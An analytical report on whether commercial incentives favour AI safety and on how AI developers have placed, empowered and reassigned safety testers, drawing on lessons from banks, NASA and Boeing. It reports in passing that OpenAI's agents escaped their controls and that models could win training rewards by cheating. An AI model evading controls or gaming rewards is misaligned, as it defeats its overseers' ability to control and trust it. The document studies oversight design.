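Customers give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety when a fault would hurt the customers themselves. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing either after an accident would be expensive. But a business pays for an assistant that won't delete its files or leak its contracts. It gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, and if the filter sometimes blocks its own chemists, it may prefer a rival product without one. Customers also respond quickly to capability. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi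 considered slow and blamed partly on a dip in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'.

Lawsuits could make a company pay for harm to strangers. In the invented example, outsiders lose $45 billion, and the company would delay if it expected to pay just over $10 billion of that in court. If it thought it had an even chance of losing the case, the award would have to be just over $20 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of lawsuits over harm its models cause. But a victim may struggle to show which model helped an attacker or that its developer was careless, and no company can pay out more than it owns. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as opposing any weakening of liability but saying that liability is not enough to ensure safety, and agrees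 with him on both points.

A stock-market listing gives a company more reputation to lose. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that when Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026, it warned that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results. Companies going public routinely list many risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic decides on a launch. Anthropic's size is more informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put its market value at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. An accident that took 1.2% off that value would cost shareholders more than $15 billion, enough to reverse the choice in the example. But a missed launch can also lower the share price.

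One developer's accident can also damage the reputation of the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company may therefore suffer however careful it is, which reduces its reward for being careful.

### Safety work that helps to sell the product

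Developers need no outside pressure to adopt some safety methods, because those methods also improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it in 2023 as one of the standard techniques for improving AI and making it safer. The race model assumes that every precaution lowers a team's score, which is wrong for a method like this.

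Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that competition can encourage responsible practices at other companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. His evidence is his own experience, and thezvi points out that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Imitation can also lower standards, and GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

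Commercial pressure affects some safety staff much more than others. A company has good reason to listen to people who make its model more reliable for paying customers, but much less reason to listen to a tester who wants to delay a launch to protect people who aren't customers, especially if nobody will ever know whether the delay prevented any harm.

### Likely but not inevitable

Developers accepted costly delays in 2026. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped their controls, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a decision it said no incident had prompted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise counts against the assumption that shareholders always punish a delay, but one morning's share price is weak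 evidence of what investors want, particularly as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend.

These delays disprove the claim that a commercial developer will never give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about companies under no outside pressure, because both companies were under pressure. OpenAI had a scandal to answer for. Anthropic had lost the support of several prominent safety researchers, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. No frontier developer has recently been free of such pressure long enough to show what it would do without it.

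Commercial incentives make a peripheral position likely but not inevitable. The strongest premise of the pessimistic argument is that much of the harm falls on outsiders, because customers, courts and investors make the company bear only part of the loss. Prevented accidents are also hard to measure. But a company loses little by waiting if it has a clear lead or loyal customers, or if its rivals wait too. Companies also choose whether to reward managers for launches, so a board could tie their bonuses to something else.

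Commercial incentives also explain a missing veto better than they explain late testing. As with the office assistant, a repair that starts early enough causes no delay, so the company should pay for it whenever it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. In the example, an early repair is worth up to $100 million to the company, even though the company bears only a tenth of the harm. If early testing and the repair would cost less than that, a company that keeps its testers out until the last week wastes its own money. Habit or poor management explains that better than the profit motive.

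## Independent or embedded: evidence from banks, spaceflight and aircraft makers

A company that wants its testers to find faults earlier can embed them with the engineers who train the model. An embedded tester hears quickly when something looks odd in the new training data, and the engineers answer her questions because they know her. But she also shares their deadline, and their boss may decide her next promotion. She may gradually come to see the model as they do, which students of regulation call capture. Working closely with the engineers also affects her methods, as with the red teamers in China who looked for faults along the same lines as the colleagues who had trained the model.

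An independent tester reports to someone outside the product team, who can pay and promote her even if she embarrasses that team. She can object more freely, but she may hear about odd training data a month late or not at all. Engineers who see her only when she brings bad news have little reason to volunteer information. In a mixed arrangement, testers work beside the developers, but someone outside the team decides the testers' pay and hears their objections.

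A fault affects a launch decision only if the tester learns about it and then presses the point. Some invented figures show how the two steps combine:

| Arrangement | Faults she learns about | Share of those she presses | Faults that reach the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Independent | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Mixed | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The mixed tester does best here because she keeps most of the engineers' trust and most of her freedom to object. If the engineers treat her as a spy and her outside boss rarely answers her calls, both of her figures might fall to 65%. She would then bring only 42% of the faults to the decision, fewer than either of the other two testers.

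### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk control among three groups, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as a bank's traders. The second line is the risk managers and compliance staff who set limits for the traders and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are controlling risk properly and reports to the board.

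Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) how AI companies could use the three-lines model. Research and product teams would own the risks they create, specialists would oversee them, and auditors would check both. He argued that this could expose risks that nobody was covering and help directors oversee management. Some jobs at AI developers currently combine work from more than one line. A safety team that builds a filter and then judges whether it is good enough is checking its own work. Anthropic also made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer.

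Schuett (2023) defends internal audit more fully in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argues that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, and that developers do not seem to follow best practices in managing risk. Without repeating the safety tests, an auditor could check whether the testers had worked on the version the company released, whether a manager had softened their report, and whether anyone had answered their recommendations. The auditor could also tell the board what the chief executive had left out.

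Schuett lists three limits. Audits add friction, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on auditors recognising when a practice isn't working. The last condition is hard to meet when experts in the field disagree about which tests work.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should visit. A company can hire outside auditors to get more independence, but each outsider who sees the technical details adds a risk of leaks. Frequent audits keep up with new models but take engineers away from their work. The case for internal audit at AI developers rests mainly on experience in other industries, so it depends on how well independent oversight has worked there.

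### Strong and weak risk managers at American banks

Banks provide some of the best statistical evidence because many of them have employed risk managers for decades and their share prices record their bad days. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that together held 78% of the system's assets at the end of 2007. They went through the companies' filings from 1994 to 2009 and combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong its risk management was:

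- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The study measured danger by tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. When a bank's risk-management index was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower. When each bank was compared only with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%. These reductions would bring a 4.7% loss down to about 4.4% and 4.1%, respectively. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis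 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

It is hard to tell whether the risk managers caused the difference. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer gets credit for the bank's existing caution. Some of the results fit this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

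To better assess whether risk management affected tail risk, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. This is reasonable evidence of an effect if the behaviour of similar-sized banks was related to a bank's later risk only through that bank's own index, which nobody can fully check.

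The study is weaker evidence about reporting lines than its emphasis on independence suggests. Two of the six facts in the index concern pay, which falls under the status explanation, and none covers whom the risk officer reported to. Merely having a risk officer was also little protection, since all of the banks had one by 2008, in the middle of the crisis, up from 40% in 1994.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

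*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the chief risk officer's reporting line itself. It used data on 372 US banks from 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and tracked their shares from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough about their risk management to be useful here. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

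Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% of their value on average. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, Aebi and colleagues compared two groups with the other 72 banks. The seven banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors did 24 percentage points better, and the six whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. Seniority does not seem to explain the gap, since all six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, as did five of the other seven.

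These effects are very large, but they come from 13 banks. The paper's statistics are compatible with a benefit of about 7 to 41 points from reporting to the board. The harm from reporting to the chief executive could be as much as 55 points or almost nothing. There was also no good way to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of other differences between the banks. A board that insists on hearing from its risk officer may be careful in many other ways.

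The results for risk committees are a warning about token structures. Having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with a return about 5 points higher. Taken literally, a committee had to meet more than six times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise returns for shareholders. A director who is independent of management can still want the company to take more risk.

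### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the crisis, created something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to create a risk committee or appoint a risk officer with banks that already had them when the law passed. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which are probably similar apart from the law's requirements. Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a risk officer made a bank safer,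 and the first gave weak evidence that a risk officer slightly increased risk.

This finding does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because the two studies measured different things. A bank can satisfy the law by giving somebody a title, whereas a high score on the index required pay, rank and an active committee. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered that banks might appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while the traders keep the power. The later study is most informative about banks near the thresholds, so it may not apply to the very largest, and other parts of the law could have hidden a small effect. Bank risk fell after the law passed, but the new posts do not appear to be the reason.

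A new risk officer may even make matters worse. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) tried to explain why banks appointed risk officers around the turn of the century and then bought far more of the new, untested derivatives. Part of their explanation is that the officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk and saw derivatives as a way to get it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that risk officers shrank the safety margins because they thought a margin for error did nothing for shareholders. The researchers also suspect that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for managing risk.

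Both things could happen at an AI developer. A head of safety who wants colleagues to find her useful might specialise in getting models released just inside the company's thresholds. Engineers might skip one of their own checks because they expect her team to catch any fault.

### Making someone answerable

Even if a title alone does little, a study of workplace diversity suggests that a company should still appoint someone, provided the person has a definite job to do. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined attempts to bring more women and black employees into management at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined the workplaces' annual reports to the federal government with a survey on when each employer had adopted any of seven common programmes, to see how the mix of managers changed after each programme began.

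Some employers tried to change how managers thought by giving them diversity training or rating them on diversity. Others offered mentoring and networks to employees who might be isolated. Others made someone responsible for diversity by appointing a manager or a committee, or by writing an affirmative action plan with yearly goals and an officer to pursue them. Training and ratings did the least to increase diversity, and mentoring and networks had modest effects. Making someone responsible led to the broadest gains, although black men benefited less than white or black women. It also made the other programmes more effective.

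Snibbe (2007), reporting on the research, gives the example of a law firm with few women. A diversity committee would probably notice that senior lawyers kept passing over women when they handed out the best cases, and that the firm's diversity training wasn't helping. It could tell the managers, help them set a target and make sure the women got the resources to do well. Without the committee, every partner could approve of the goal and assume that another partner was working on it, much as the AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed assumed that someone further along the chain would deal with bias.

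An employer that appoints a diversity manager may care more about diversity than one that doesn't, so Kalev and colleagues could not be certain that the appointment caused the improvement. Their data also grouped together all managers above the lowest supervisors, so the gains may have been limited to ranks well below the top.

The people responsible were mostly ordinary employees with no special independence. The study therefore supports making a particular person answerable for the result, but it does not show that this person needs to work outside the departments she is trying to change.

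### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had grown used to damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident.

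The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and that managers had turned down or cancelled their requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam, but they accepted the analysis and did not press for the photographs.

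NASA's headquarters safety office was independent on paper, but it had no direct authority over the safety staff who dealt with the shuttle. Those staff relied on the shuttle programme for their resources and lacked the means to carry out their own detailed analyses. In committee meetings, they usually faced people from the programme who knew more than they did. Such dependence on a programme is the main weakness of embedded staff, and the shuttle safety staff lacked the inside knowledge that is supposed to make up for it.

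Rocha, the engineer with the knowledge, had no safe way to take it over his managers' heads. Giving the safety office its own budget would not have been enough to get the photographs unless someone like him could also have reached that office.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

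In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of specialists who could run their own tests on a programme's problems. In 2005 the agency's chief engineer gave selected engineers formal authority over technical requirements, bypassing the programme managers. NASA revised the system the following year so that this authority ran through its field centres. Engineers could then work inside a programme every day while answering to someone outside it on technical matters.

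An early test came in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might still break off one part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

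Shuttles had survived foam strikes for years before Columbia, so the safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. But two senior officials stated their objection at the meeting and explained it publicly, and the head of the agency had to take personal responsibility for rejecting it. In 2003 an objection had stayed in an unsent email. The new arrangement left the final decision with the administrator, so its value depended on his willingness to listen and on a record of what the safety officials had told him.

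### Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to certify work on its behalf. They are about as embedded as a checker can be, because the company whose product they approve also pays them. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who answered to it directly. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed them itself.

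Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its 2020 report on the crashes, a US House committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress then ordered the FAA to convene an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published its report in February 2024.

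By then Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees to make them more independent. The panel thought this had helped by giving managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the certifying staff or retaliate against them, and by sending a clearer message about the staff's independence. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that help decide whom to lay off.

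An employee whose new boss protects her from an angry programme manager may still wonder who will rank her in the next round of cuts. Even if she has never seen anyone punished, if she thinks there is a small chance she could lose her job for objecting, she may object only to faults she is completely sure about, and safety problems seldom look certain at first.

The reorganisation also changed little in the rest of the company. The panel found that senior managers and other employees had very different ideas of Boeing's safety culture. Some of the people it interviewed, including certifying staff, doubted that they could use the company's reporting systems without retaliation. The panel also criticised Boeing for giving too little weight to human factors, the study of how pilots use an aircraft. Improving certifiers' independence does not help much if the designers have not consulted enough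 pilots.

In January 2024, shortly before the report appeared, the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The expert panel did not investigate that accident, and a better reporting line for the people who certify designs would probably not have prevented it, because the mistake happened on the factory floor.

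The FAA has used its own inspectors as a second check. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it handed back part of that work, and Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing's staff regularly miss faults that the inspectors find, alternating should make the difference visible within months.

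### What carries over to AI developers

Aircraft certifiers compare a design with published rules that the manufacturer did not write. AI evaluators have few settled standards, so they often have to decide what counts as a dangerous result as well as whether the model has produced one. This weakens independent reviewers, because a product manager who dislikes a finding can dispute the standard. It also makes it easier for embedded reviewers to adjust the standard without noticing. A developer can reduce both problems by having someone outside the product team write down the threshold for a dangerous result before testing begins.

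Short release cycles make the case for embedding reviewers stronger at an AI developer than at Boeing. Certifying a new airliner takes years, so an outside reviewer has time to learn how the aircraft works. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and a reviewer who spends three weeks learning how the engineers trained a model may have little time left to test it. Reviewers therefore need access to the training runs from the start, and an independent team would have to negotiate for it each time unless the company guaranteed it in writing.

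The bank studies depend on a long record of losses, which AI developers lack. A year has about 250 trading days, so Ellul and Yerramilli had roughly a dozen bad days for each bank each year. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and nobody has a comparable measure of how close each came to an accident. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether AI safety teams that report to the board do better. For the same reason, a good evaluator who recommends a delay has no record of successful predictions to support her.

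Other lessons do not depend on accident statistics. Columbia's safety staff needed their own budget and analysts, and for AI evaluators that budget has to include computing time. Boeing's experience suggests checking who controls evaluators' pay, promotion and layoffs, as well as whom they formally report to. NASA's later arrangement is the most promising one to copy. Under it, evaluators would work with a model's developers throughout training, a manager outside the project would review the evaluators' performance, and any executive who overruled them would have to record the reasons.

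Moving evaluators to a different model every year or so could limit capture, although each time they would lose some of the inside knowledge that made them useful.

Shares are harder to deal with. AI developers pay many of their staff partly in company stock, so an evaluator can gain from a successful launch even if her manager has no part in it. An evaluator with $2 million in shares would gain $100,000 if a popular new model raised the share price by 5%. A company could pay its evaluators in cash instead, but it would have to offer enough to keep them from moving to the product team.

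## How AI developers have reassigned safety work

A company that finds its safety testers too close to the product team, or too far from it, can reassign them. Reassignment means changing who is answerable for safety work, or changing what those people have to do it with. Six things can move, and they need not move together:

- Reporting line. A red team that answered to the head of research may start answering to the head of policy.
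- Budget and computing. A team may lose its own allocation of chips and have to ask another department for time on theirs.
- Staff. People transfer to other teams, leave the company or arrive on loan.
- Decision rights. A team that had to sign off on each release may become one that only gives advice, or the reverse.
- Access to information. A tester who joins a product team sees that product's plans early but may stop seeing everyone else's.
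- Freedom to publish. A new manager may want to approve every paper, or may ask for more of them.

Outsiders usually hear about a new reporting line or a transfer of staff because employees notice these changes and some talk to reporters. The other four kinds of change matter at least as much but are harder to see from outside. Headlines about disbanded teams therefore give an incomplete picture of those teams' influence. A team can also keep its name and manager but lose its computing power without the public ever knowing.

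### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a developer dissolving a safety team and spreading its work among other teams. OpenAI created it in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who ran alignment research. Leike gave mid-2027 as the deadline in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

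OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team was for a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so the amount was fixed while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's total had tripled in the following year, the pledge would have equaled less than 7% of the new total, even if the company had delivered it all at once. The pledge was also vague. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could have counted computing time that other departments used. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that Superalignment never received the promised share.

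Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, but Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time.

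The evidence doesn't support Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. A company could take the risk seriously and still think that alignment researchers do more good working alongside the people who train the models, and OpenAI has since credited long-running alignment projects with improving Astra. The shortage of computing power is harder to explain this way. Lawfare quotes Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had publicly chosen computing power as its measure of how much the problem mattered, and by these accounts the team was already falling short of that measure while its leaders, staff and reporting line were still in place.

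Many of the people who could have carried the work into other teams soon left. Fortune (2024) named eight more departing researchers in August, including John Schulman, the co-founder who by then led alignment. According to Obsolete, he went to Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November. Some may have left because of the dissolution and others because a rival offered more money or freedom, but a list of names doesn't show why each person left.

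### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when team leader Miles Brundage resigned. A group of economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams.

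Brundage wrote in an online post that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles. He didn't accuse the company of a particular lapse, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left about a month later and said that some of the past year's changes at OpenAI had unsettled her.

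Some of Brundage's projects went to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team too. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist, so any project he had taken over from Brundage needed another owner after 16 months. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the seven were doing similar work in different roles, but the company did not disclose which roles.

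An essay from The Fletcher School, a graduate school of international affairs, discussed the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team alongside the company's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. The word was already missing from the statement for 2024, the year OpenAI created the team, so the two events are less closely connected than they look. The team is also weaker evidence about safety than Superalignment, because OpenAI set up Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission and there is no sign that a release ever depended on it.

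Achiam's new post did not last long. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that he had left, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been head of ethics for less than a year. The safety departures were not necessarily protests, since the sales and operations chiefs were also leaving and one source described the wider departures as the overdue removal of underperforming leaders. By then OpenAI was reorganising its alignment teams again.

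### Microsoft and Meta move the work into product teams

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he replied that the pressure would remain and that the work was shifting towards the product teams. Microsoft laid off the last members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

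Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal rules, and Aether, a committee that advises its leaders. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, so it could fairly say that it had not abandoned the field. The former Ethics and Society team made the narrower complaint that product groups didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team had been the one showing them how.

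The team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could hurt artists' income by imitating their styles, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting any of the team's suggestions, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response. If the employees are right, this case suggests the team had little influence even before Microsoft abolished it.

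Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members joined the generative AI product group, formed that February, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Layoffs had already shrunk the team. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before colleagues would adopt its proposals.

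In August 2025, after Meta had reassigned its responsible-AI team, Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed those passages. According to Reuters, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Nobody can know whether a separate responsible-AI team would have objected, or whether its objection would have changed the rules.

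### Google splits its reviewers from its researchers

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI principles. It carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the team after its leader left the post, and had moved the reviewers to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products.

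A second move followed a public embarrassment. In February Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people because some were historically absurd, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised structural changes. In April he moved the responsible-AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. He also moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where he said Google was investing more in testing.

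Google had a good argument for moving the researchers, because they could then raise problems while a model was still in training. Moving the reviewers is harder to judge. In Trust and Safety they can see how people misuse existing products, but reviews of principles may have to compete for attention with immediate problems such as fraud and spam. Google's documentation was still not reliably prompt after the moves. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a model card.

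### Where Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sits

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what the company's most advanced models could do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, described about 15 researchers inside the policy division, which co-founder Jack Clark led. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. A few months earlier, team member Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, had described the team as embedded in both policy and research.

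Clark told Goldman that he had deliberately put the team under policy so that its evidence could guide public debate as well as company decisions. The team had explicit instructions to publicise what it found, which Goldman reports was unusual among AI developers. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, thought this probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how talk about safety "doubles as strategy". A head of product would have reason to dislike both alarming results about AI in general and results that make the company look careless. A head of policy has mixed incentives, because only the first kind helps him argue for regulation.

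The team still had a role in releases while it sat under policy. In February 2025, a controlled trial indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five team members who were at a conference spent hours reviewing the results but still weren't sure the model was safe, so Anthropic held it back for ten days, according to Hvylya, which relays an investigation by *TIME*. The delay was short, but the testers' uncertainty was enough to cause it, without proof of danger.

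On 11 March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team from its policy division into a new unit called the Anthropic Institute, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute's initial staff at around 30, drawn from the red team and two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Clark, who already oversaw the red team, became the Institute's head, and Sarah Heck took over public policy. In November, Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) still described Clark as running the Institute.

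This answers part of Weedon's concern, because the testers no longer share a division with the people who press Anthropic's views on export controls and energy. But they now share one with economists and social scientists rather than the engineers who train Claude. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page described the team's researchers as turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. Anthropic did not mention release decisions when it announced the Institute, so outsiders can't tell whether the team's doubts could still delay a launch.

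### OpenAI gives its board a power to delay

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike published his reasons for leaving, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own management. He left the committee in September, when it became the independent body under Zico Kolter that can delay a release.

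This reassignment gave the board the power to delay a launch, while the people who test models and their budgets stayed under management. That power does more for safety staff than a new manager would, because a tester's findings can now reach someone who has the authority to act on them and no launch to protect.

The committee's use of this power is secret. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. If the committee never delays anything, it may be weak, or it may get what it wants by asking awkward questions early. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the committee's work is confidential.

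### Anthropic lends 150 engineers to security

A company can also strengthen safety work by lending it people without changing who is responsible for it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 but didn't disclose the details until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because well-resourced attackers might want to steal its Mythos model and its staff were using many more autonomous agents.

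Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

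If the 150 engineers stayed for three months on average, Anthropic gave up 450 engineer-months of product work. That is better evidence of the work's priority than giving someone a new title. But much of the work also protected the company itself. Engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to customer data and to model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit would also want fewer accounts to have that access.

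Anthropic also interrupted some of its training. Reinforcement learning takes place in simulated tasks called environments. If a model can get a high score in one by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to the environments in use. The freeze lasted about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could win by cheating, and reinstated each one only after fixing it, so the people checking the environments could in effect set a condition for training.

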